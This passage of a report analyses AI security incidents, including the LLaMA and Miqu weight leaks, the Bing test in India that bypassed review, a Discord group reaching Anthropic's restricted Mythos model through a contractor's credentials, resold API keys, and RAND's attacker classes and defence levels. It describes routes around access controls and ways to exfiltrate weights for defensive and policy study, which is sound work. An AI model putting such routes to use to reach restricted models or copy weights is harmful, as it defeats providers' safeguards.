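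A company can also put a model online too early. Shortly before OpenAI launched its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, people noticed pages for them under accounts that included OpenAI staff. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that the pages soon disappeared, but that a configuration file had leaked. This doesn't seem to have bothered OpenAI much, since a sample question in its *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions the leaked details and asks the model to work out part of its own architecture. Nothing shows that anyone obtained the weights early, and OpenAI was about to publish them.

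If a company accidentally publishes a closed model's weights, even a few hours could be long enough for others to copy them. Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM 2 in 2024 and withdrew them the same day because its researchers had missed a required test. By then several people had downloaded and reposted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The researchers meant to publish the model, so this was closer to an unauthorised release than a leak, but accidentally published weights would spread just as easily.

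Companies may also connect a model to the internet and forget to require a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2 percent of which had a basic login barrier. The count covers AI services in general, and many of them may run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

### Defences against honest mistakes

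Accidental leaks are easier to prevent than theft in one respect, because nobody is trying to defeat the defences. A thief who knows that large transfers set off an alarm will copy the weights in small pieces, but a careless engineer won't, so even a crude alarm may catch the mistake. But a mistake can happen in any system at any time, including on a website that nobody considers sensitive. Threats of dismissal may backfire by persuading the person who notices a leak to keep quiet.

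The most basic defence for the weights is a register of every copy. RAND considers it critical to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. A company can't encrypt or delete a copy it has forgotten. A register that people fill in by hand will miss the copies they forget, so the company also needs software that searches its machines for files that look like weights. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and never on employees' own devices. The company can set up an alert for when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, so it can ask why. Most people who have made an honest mistake will delete the file.

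Encrypting stored files protects them if a drive is lost or stolen, as long as the key isn't on the same drive. It gives less protection against a badly configured folder, because some storage services automatically decrypt files for anyone with permission to read them. If the folder is set to give everyone that permission by mistake, anyone can get the decrypted files.

A scanner can check code for keys and other secrets before it leaves the developer's computer, and block the upload if it finds any. Some will still get through, so the company should also be able to cancel a key within minutes of an alert, without waiting for the employee who owns it to respond. Keys that expire after a few days limit the damage even if nobody notices the leak.

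The simplest release check for a software package is a list of the files that belong in it, with a program that stops the release if it finds anything else. After the first Claude Code leak, adding a permanent test for source maps would have taken very little work. For a website or a model page, someone can log out and try to open the unpublished material. RAND recommends training employees about configuration errors and, at a higher level of security, enforcing rules through code. Enforcement through code is more dependable because employees can forget their training.

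| Case | Did it expose weights? | What would probably have stopped it | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos drafts | No | Private settings by default; a check by someone logged out | Encrypting the weights |
| Claude Code | No | A release check that rejects source maps | A register of weights |
| xAI key | No, only use of the models | A scan before upload; cancelling the key at the first alert would have cut the exposure short | Alerts on copying weights |
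| Hugging Face key found by Wiz | Probably | A scan before upload; a key that expired quickly would have limited the risk | Deleting the project copy |
| gpt-oss pages | Not known | A check that test pages were private | A scan for keys |

Encryption, copying alerts and a register of weights are among the main protections in the EU's Code, but they would have done little in most of these cases. A company with only these protections would still have leaked its drafts, source code and keys. They are still worth having because losing the weights would do the most harm, and they may be part of the reason weights rarely appear in the list.

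### Hard cases

The engineer's public folder would count as a leak even if the logs had shown that nobody opened it, because the definition depends on exposure and not on whether anyone took advantage of it. Companies often can't tell whether somebody downloaded an exposed file, and if the logs are missing, they should assume that a copy exists. Requiring proof of misuse would also exclude most exposed keys, including xAI's, since KrebsOnSecurity reported what the key made possible but not that anyone had misused it. Companies would learn more slowly if they studied only the leaks that had victims.

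Negligence is harder to classify. xAI's exposure still seems accidental, even though it lasted 59 days and an automatic email warned an employee about it. Someone who knowingly leaves access open has arguably accepted that others will use it, but the unanswered email doesn't show that the employee read it, let alone that xAI agreed to share its models. Anthropic's repeated mistake with Claude Code is also evidence of poor checks rather than consent.

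An accidental leak becomes an unauthorised release from the moment someone who understands the exposure decides to let it continue. For example, a manager who wants the company's model to be free for everyone might find the weights in a public folder, tell nobody and wait for strangers to download them. Investigators would need his messages to prove that he left the folder open deliberately, because it would look the same either way. Even if a leak is accidental, a regulator can still punish the company for careless security.

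A leak can also be the first step of a theft, as when an intruder copies the weights using a password that an employee left in public code. Even minor details, such as how a company names its internal systems, can help an outsider guess where a restricted model runs. Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) describes a deliberate entry. The entry was therefore not itself a leak, whatever weakness the researchers used.

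Distinguishing the leak from the theft matters most when the company responds. Cancelling the leaked password ends the leak, but an intruder who has already used it may have created other accounts or copied other keys. The company also has to search its network for the intruder and check whether they reached the model weights.

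## Unauthorised release

An unauthorised release occurs when someone with legitimate access to a model deliberately makes it available to others without the authority to do so. There are two distinct kinds. In a rogue release, an employee, customer or research partner publishes the weights or passes them on against the provider's wishes. In an unapproved launch, part of the company or one of its partners puts a model into use without the approval that the company's rules require.

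In a rogue release, one person acts against the provider and the weights leave its control. An unapproved launch is usually an attempt to get a product out for the company, and the model often stays on servers that the company or its partner can switch off. Recital 115 doesn't specify which of the two it means. The EU's Code groups unauthorised releases with model theft, which suggests that it mainly means releases in which the weights are lost.

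### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Google and OpenAI let people use their newest models only through an app or an API, but Meta gave out copies so that outsiders could study problems such as bias and false statements. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to decide case by case which applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories would receive a copy. The licence allowed only non-commercial use.

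On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for its LLaMA model, someone posted a torrent of it on the anonymous message board 4chan, The Verge reported. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete, and the file stays available as long as a few of them leave their computers running. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is small enough to store on a laptop.

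Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It sent takedown requests, and a copy on GitHub went offline after Meta complained of copyright infringement. The head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. The torrent still worked days later, according to Analytics India Magazine. The takedowns made the model a little harder to find but did not remove the copies people already had.

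The usual account is that an approved recipient posted the file. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", so whoever posted it may instead have got a copy by lying on the application. That person would never have had legitimate access, and the leak would be closer to theft by deception.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protection it had. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether an API or a sandbox on Meta's own machines would have been enough. They also complained that LLaMA would write a letter begging for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do.

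The senators were right that Meta could have foreseen the release, but their evidence of harm was weaker. Three months after the torrent appeared, their examples of how people had used LLaMA were automated Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took down, partly for giving wrong information. The senators also conceded that full copies of a model allow kinds of research that closed systems don't.

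### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" posted the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it expected prompts in the format Mistral used and that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Some suspected that Mistral had quietly released it, because the company often released models that way.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that Mistral had rounded the weights so the model could run on weaker computers.

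Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand a takedown. He called the model old and hinted that better ones were coming, so the loss probably mattered less to Mistral than losing its newest model would have. A takedown would have come too late anyway. In the discussion under his comment, *Might consider attribution*, a user wrote that people had already converted the files to 16-bit format several times. Conversion doesn't restore the precision lost in rounding, but it makes the model easier to train further. Another user called the model stolen and pointed out that an early version might have serious flaws Mistral had not yet found.

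Both cases became public because the people who posted the files wanted everyone to have them. An employee who gives a copy to one friend also makes an unauthorised release, but nobody else may ever hear of it. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often unauthorised releases happen.

### Launches without approval

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that Microsoft had reportedly not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months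 Ago* (Al-Sibai) describes signs of similar misbehaviour in India by late November 2022.

Microsoft at first said that the test had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it admitted that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. This admission is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's second-hand account because it went against Microsoft's interests. The later approval doesn't make the test authorised in retrospect and, if anything, shows staff that they can skip the review and get approval afterwards.

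The test also caused trouble between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says he failed to tell them about it. He also told them that the joint committee had approved three additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) counts the launch in India among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in 2023.

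In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati spoke under oath, but this is one person's account, in a case brought by the owner of a competing AI company. It also concerns what Altman told her, and doesn't establish that the model was released without a review.

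People can also skip a review by accident, as happened with Microsoft's WizardLM 2, which the company published and withdrew within hours in April 2024. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a news report quoted by Slashdot. The researchers apologised for missing the toxicity test. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, they wrote that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well.

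Microsoft could change Bing at any time, but it could not recall WizardLM 2. It was also in a weaker legal position than Meta had been with LLaMA, because the WizardLM team had released two of the three models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. People who reposted those models could reasonably think they had permission. To stop them, Microsoft would probably have had to argue that its own team had no authority to grant the licence.

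A launch is unauthorised only if it breaks a written rule, and companies write most of these rules themselves. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that most such efforts remained voluntary. Launching a model without review may be reckless, but it isn't unauthorised if the company has no review board or if its rules let the chief executive waive the review and he did so. A regulator who only counted broken rules would therefore make the companies with the strictest rules look worst.

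### What prevents, what deters and what only identifies

The usual defences do different jobs, and most of them work against only one kind of unauthorised release.

| Defence | Main effect | LLaMA and Miqu | India test and WizardLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer recipients | Makes a rogue release less likely | Might have helped Meta; Mistral already had only a few | No help |
| Hosted access in place of copies | Prevents recipients from sharing the weights | Would have stopped both | Would have let Microsoft withdraw WizardLM 2 |
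| A distinct mark in each copy | Identifies the source afterwards; may deter | Did not stop either | No help |
| Approval by two or more people | Prevents one person from acting alone | No help once copies were outside | Might have caught the missed test |
| Contracts | Deter | Failed | Could oblige a partner to wait for approval |
| Background checks | Prevent some risky appointments | Unlikely to help | No help |
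| Release gate | Prevents unapproved launches | No help, since both companies had chosen to share copies | Would have stopped both if software enforced it |

Giving a model to fewer recipients can greatly reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose that each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the model on, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 63 percent with 1,000 recipients and about 2 percent with 20. Nobody knows the real odds, and Mistral's loss shows that a model can leak even when few recipients have it.

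Hosted access is more reliable because recipients never receive the weights and so can't post them. But researchers can't freely examine the model's internals or retrain it, which was much of the reason for sharing LLaMA. The provider's own staff also still have access to the weights. For staff, RAND favours interfaces that let them work with a model without being able to copy out the whole file.

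A provider can watermark a model by making tiny changes to the weights that don't noticeably affect its answers, using a different pattern for each recipient. If a copy appears online, the pattern shows whose it was. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA torrent contained an identifier meant for tracing leakers, though Meta had apparently not acted on it at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, knew within days that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark. Someone who alters the weights enough may be able to remove a watermark. The watermark also identifies the copy rather than the person who posted it, so if an intruder steals a researcher's copy and posts it, the evidence will point to the researcher.

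Requiring approval from at least two people is the best protection against an employee acting alone. The system withholds the key that decrypts the weights, or the permission to export them, until a second person approves the request. The employee then has to recruit or fool a colleague. Fooling one is easier if that colleague approves so many routine requests that they have stopped reading them. The rule also gives little protection if an administrator can switch it off alone.

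Contracts mainly restrain people who already intend to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that the Stanford team behind Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, held back its weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta. Meanwhile, anyone willing to ignore the rules could download the original LLaMA weights from the torrent. Background checks might reveal debts or a history of fraud, but someone who sincerely believes that models should be free will probably have a clean record. Mistral would also have struggled to vet everyone its customers employed.

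A release gate blocks a model's release until a named person has signed off on it. Without a named person, a vague duty to "get approval" lets everyone assume that someone else has gotten it. Murati said she heard about a legal clearance from Altman. A gate that required the responsible lawyer's own written decision would not have relied on a secondhand report. The gate should also be built into the software, so that the publishing account rejects uploads, or the servers block public traffic, until the approval is on file. A team that has forgotten the process then finds out before the launch. The rules also have to cover small trials on real users, or staff will avoid the gate by calling a launch a test.

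Someone outside the company can also control a release. In June 2026 Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). A chief executive might waive his own company's rule, but he can't waive an official's approval. However, officials can only rule on launches they know about, and they might never hear of a quiet trial like the one in India.

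### Whistleblowers, conviction and regret

When Kokotajlo told a newspaper about the test in India, he disclosed information about a model but gave nobody the use of it. That is not an unauthorised release, even if a company regards it as a breach of confidence. The same would be true if an employee gave a reporter the emails described in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Leaking a document that contained a working password or a detailed training recipe would be more serious, because the reader could use it to access a model or build one.

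Companies should be careful about relying on secrecy agreements to prevent releases, because broad ones can also silence warnings that no statute protects. A limit on copying terabytes of weights does not have this side effect, since whistleblowers rarely need the weights to make their case. Emails, for example, can show that security is poor. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left, and risked losing equity that he valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop the clause. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised Kokotajlo's group, noted that whistleblower laws typically protect reports of illegal activity, while many dangers in AI may break no law.

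An employee who publishes the weights because she sincerely believes everyone should have them has still made a rogue release. Her best argument is that open models have done more good than harm. *Runaway LLaMA* reached that judgment in 2023, qualified with "so far", and it may have been right. But Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, which LLaMA could not. If she is wrong, nobody can take back the weights, whereas a company can publicly correct a whistleblower's factual errors. A provider that plans an open release can also test the model first and leave dangerous material out of its training data, while she publishes the model as it is. She may be willing to lose her job over it, so the company can't rely on punishment and has to make it impossible for one person to copy the weights.

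A release is unauthorised only if nobody with the authority to approve it had done so at the time, so an approved open release that the provider later regrets does not count. The outcome would be the same, however. If Microsoft's board had approved WizardLM 2 and then changed its mind, the company would still have deleted the files, and people who had downloaded them would still have kept their copies. A release gate does not prevent this if the person in charge of it approves the release. It would be better for the provider to offer hosted access for some months first, while it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

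For the same reason, Mensch's good humour did not make the Miqu release authorised. If forgiveness afterwards counted as permission, employees could post a model and hope to be forgiven. A harder case would be a provider that handed out copies in the hope that someone would post them, which would amount to an open release that the provider could deny. The senators came close to suggesting that Meta had done this with LLaMA when they noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta's takedown requests are evidence against that suggestion.

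## Unauthorised access to a restricted model

An outsider with unauthorised access can query a model, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. A provider that discovers the outsider can cut off their access the same day, which Meta and Mistral could not do once their weights were public.

Unauthorised access to an ordinary chatbot does little harm beyond the unpaid bill, since the intruder gets nothing that a paying customer couldn't. It matters much more when a provider thinks a model is too dangerous for general use and limits it to approved users, because anyone who gets around the restriction can use the abilities that worried the provider.

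### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic expected other models to match Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills before long, possibly in the hands of people who would not use them safely. It restricted access so that the 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing could repair their software first. The restriction also excluded some defenders, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to an Axios report cited in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

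Even brief access to Mythos could be dangerous. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to working exploits. An outsider who did the same could keep using the exploits after losing access to the model, until someone fixed the flaws.

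Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The reporters relied on one unnamed person and documentation they had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also gave them screenshots and a live demonstration. This makes the group's access hard to doubt, but most of the other details depend on the unnamed person's word.

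An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives that person's account. The group met on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models, and used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that companies had left exposed. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of the models and the evaluation software. A recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers with training, had revealed the format Anthropic used for its models' online locations. The group used this format to correctly guess the location of Mythos Preview.

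Many reports said that the group had guessed a web address. Kyars (2026), in *Mythos*, objects that a guessed address should produce only an error message. In his reconstruction, the failure was that the contractor's existing permissions also worked for a model the contractor had no clearance to use. Kyars was working from press reports, and Anthropic's public statement doesn't go into this much detail, but his explanation would explain why the group needed the contractor. He also notes that Mercor had confirmed it was affected by an attack involving LiteLLM, a software tool. A weakness in one supplier's software may therefore have helped outsiders reach Anthropic's model through a different supplier.

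Hart (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that the group went unnoticed for two weeks before a reporter uncovered the access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. By 28 April, Anthropic had revoked the group's access and reported no other concerns about access, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026).

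Everything about the contractor, Mercor and the guess comes from Bloomberg's source, not Anthropic, as does the claim that the group only wanted to play with new models. The source said the group's members built simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. This may be true, but the source had an obvious reason to make the group sound harmless. Anthropic could check this account if it kept logs of the conversations.

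The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later assurance, unless the same revocation ended access to those models too or the contractor had permission to use them.

Other accounts differ on smaller points. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dates the access both to February and to the day of the model's debut, which was in April. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center dates the preview to 14 April, a week after it took place, and counts three unauthorised users. The Next Web describes the contractor as currently employed, but this is unclear from the extract of Bloomberg's report.

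Others may have gained access too. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said that if a random Discord forum could reach the model, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the forum had help from someone with a login. But a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and it would have more money to offer. In June, *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that the White House suspected a group linked to China had accessed the model. A suspicion reported at third hand is weak evidence that this happened.

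### Stolen and resold keys

An outsider who knows no one at a contractor can still reach a restricted model with someone else's API key. The key that an xAI employee left on GitHub in 2025 would have let anyone who found it query dozens of private models. Criminals also collect such keys and sell access through them.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued one such group, which it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft says the group collected customers' login details that were exposed online, used them to get into accounts for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and sold access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Two months later Microsoft named four people it believed to be among the group's developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

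Resale makes it harder for a provider to know who its users are. Fox News reports that services reselling access to American frontier models operate openly in China. The provider sees only the reseller's account, which may belong to an innocent customer or be one of the fraudulent accounts that rival developers open to train their own models. If an employee of a Glasswing partner lost a key that worked from any computer, a reseller could use it to offer a restricted model to hundreds of people. Cancelling the key would cut them all off, but only after someone noticed the loss.

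### Would the usual defences have kept the group out?

The most useful defence would have been to require separate permission for each model. A secure system checks both who a user is (authentication) and what that user may do (authorisation). The contractor could apparently pass the first check, but should have failed the second because nobody had approved this person for Mythos Preview. Such a check would have blocked the group even if they knew the exact address.

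Secret addresses protect a model poorly because they turn up in code, documents and the records of every company that uses them. Anthropic could have changed its naming format after the Mercor breach, which Hart notes was known before the model's release. That would have taken little effort and might have delayed the group. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the industry has dealt with for 20 years.

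Companies should also remove contractors' access rights as soon as their work ends. It is disputed whether this contractor's work had ended. If it had, prompt removal would have ended the access before Mythos Preview was announced. If the contractor was still employed, narrower rights were needed, such as access to only the models in the current assignment, expiring when it ended.

Individual credentials give each person a separate login, ideally tied to a physical device that is awkward to share. The public accounts don't explain how several people came to use one contractor's access. If they were sharing a password, a device check might have stopped everyone except the contractor, who could still have typed in the others' questions. Individual logins also let a provider cancel one person's access without cutting off a whole vendor.

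Anthropic's June security requirements for new Glasswing partners are sensible, since Lindner estimated that thousands of people probably had access at the first partners alone. But the Discord group apparently got in through a firm that evaluated models, so the requirements should also cover evaluators and other suppliers. A provider can't watch every vendor closely, so its own servers should refuse any request from an account without permission for that model.

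Monitoring should have been easier than usual because so few people were supposed to have the model. Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic could log and track its use. Software that looked for dangerous questions would probably have missed the group, because someone testing a new model might also build a simple website. Checking who was using the model would have been better. For example, Anthropic could have sent each approved organisation a weekly list of its accounts that had used the model and asked it to confirm them. Any account that no organisation recognised would have stood out. An automatic check against the list of approved users would be faster, but a working check may as well block the request, which leaves the weekly review to catch errors in the list itself.

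Revoking access quickly limits the harm, but only once someone notices the intruder, and in April most of the delay was in noticing. By contrast, in June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

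### Lent accounts and banned countries

Suppose an engineer at an approved company lends his login to a friend who works elsewhere. The friend's access is unauthorised, even though the account is valid and the engineer agreed to share it. The engineer has broken the rules, but he has not released the model, because the friend never receives the weights and the provider can close the account. If the provider had licensed the account for a whole team, a colleague on that team could use it legitimately. If a permitted user persuades the model to ignore its safeguards, his access is still authorised, though the answers he gets are forbidden.

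Suppose the engineer doesn't share his login but uses it on a trip to a country where the provider doesn't allow access. If his permission depends on where he is, this is unauthorised access too. Anthropic treats location as a condition of use. When it accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts, it said they had broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service (Fortune, 2026). The engineer's trip is less worrying than a stranger's break-in because the provider has already vetted him. But someone in that country could take his laptop, so the rule is useful even when the traveller is trustworthy.

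Governments can also change who may use a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the June order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". A French engineer at an approved company could have used Mythos 5 legitimately one day and been barred the next, even if Anthropic still consented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

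SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, is a borderline case. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic added it to Project Glasswing in early June, then revoked its access at the White House's request. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, in The Asia Business Daily, summarises a Washington Post account of a South Korean telecom company suspected of links to China. SK Telecom itself had only seven employees in China, and the concern was about the Chinese interests of its parent, SK Group. SK Telecom had Anthropic's permission until Anthropic withdrew it, so its earlier use was authorised. If approving the company was a mistake, the remedy is to vet partners more carefully, because better login security would still have admitted SK Telecom.

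## Theft of weights by intruders and spies

Model theft means deliberately taking a model's weights without being entitled to them. The thief may be a hacker abroad, an employee with a login, or an intelligence service that has recruited such an employee. A thief who has copied the weights can keep using the model after the provider discovers the theft. By contrast, Anthropic could end SK Telecom's use of Claude Mythos by revoking its access, because the carrier never had the weights.

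*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and proposes a level of defence for each. Most public discussion of this threat uses its terms. The EU's Code also draws on it, and people who say an AI company is "at level 3" usually mean level 3 on RAND's scale.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. They describe single operations, and each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

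| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
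| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The two highest classes, OC4 and OC5, also have state powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether an AI company faces OC4 or OC5 depends on how badly a government wants its model, and that could change within weeks of a launch.

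The budgets understate what a state can do. A software exploit might cost $500,000 to develop, but an agency that already owns one can use it again for much less. A company that tries to make an attack "too expensive" may be counting development costs that the attacker has already paid.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its report's conclusion). Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The others were government security officials, specialists from the wider security industry and experts on insider threats. RAND also searched published sources for real attacks. It listed an attack method if it found evidence of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that remain secret.

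The result was a list of 38 methods in nine categories. Attackers can exploit a software flaw to run their own code on a company's machines, or use stolen passwords. They can break the system that controls access, or avoid it by finding a copy of the weights with weaker protection. Some methods exploit weaknesses particular to AI software. Others involve eavesdropping or reaching networks that have no internet connection. Physical access is the largest category, with seven methods that range from planting a device to a military takeover of the building. The last two categories are attacks through suppliers and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

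Many of these attacks need little skill or money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

The experts then helped RAND score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds another 20, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores:

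| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting one unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of unknown flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
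| Defeating physical protection in hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. The high scores are therefore less alarming than they look. The 5 for deceiving staff means that a criminal gang would very probably get a useful foothold at such a company, but it would still need other methods to reach the weights.

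Attacks with low scores can still pose a substantial risk. RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that score covers chances of success as high as 20 percent. If ten groups independently try an attack that has a 5 percent chance of success, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If each group has a 20 percent chance, that rises to about 89 percent.

### Bribes, threats and planted employees

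A spy inside the company may already have the login that an outside hacker would spend months trying to steal. Even without permission to read the weights, he could help steal them by telling his handlers which machines hold them, plugging in a device, or approving a colleague's request without asking why.

According to RAND's scores, criminals are as likely as an ordinary state operation to succeed with bribery or extortion. States are much better at getting an agent hired, probably because they can train a candidate and wait years for a result. Background checks do little to stop someone from blackmailing an honest engineer after she is hired.

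Experts disagreed more about far-reaching attacks than about ordinary hacking, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. The worry is even greater for trade secrets that people can carry in their heads. Participants in a workshop on those secrets ranked human spying as the most urgent threat, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

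Besides requiring two people to approve anything sensitive, a company can reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND favours could ease this dispute, because they would let hundreds of people do their jobs while only a few could take the weights. But attackers would then target the interfaces.

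### What each security level adds

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are cumulative, and each should stop attackers in the category with the same number. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1 on the attack method that the defence blocks. It then adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts.

A company can get much of SL1 by using modern cloud services sensibly. It needs multi-factor login, regular updates, basic training and limits on who can open sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products rather than build their own, which are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

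At **SL2**, the company follows good industry practice everywhere. It keeps the weights only on servers, tracks every copy, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to find weaknesses. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

A company at **SL3** has to assume attackers have access it doesn't know about. It moves the weights to dedicated machines, monitors how people use them and starts a programme to detect insider threats. It sets up honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. An elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code tries to break in. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so that they stay protected if one layer fails.

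RAND put criminal gangs and insiders together in SL3 because defending against either costs about as much. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so the level includes both sets. Combining them is also practical because a hacker using an employee's stolen login appears in the company's systems as an insider. The drawback is that "nearly SL3" can describe a company that has excellent protection against gangs but lets any senior researcher copy the weights, as well as one that guards well against insiders but poorly against gangs.

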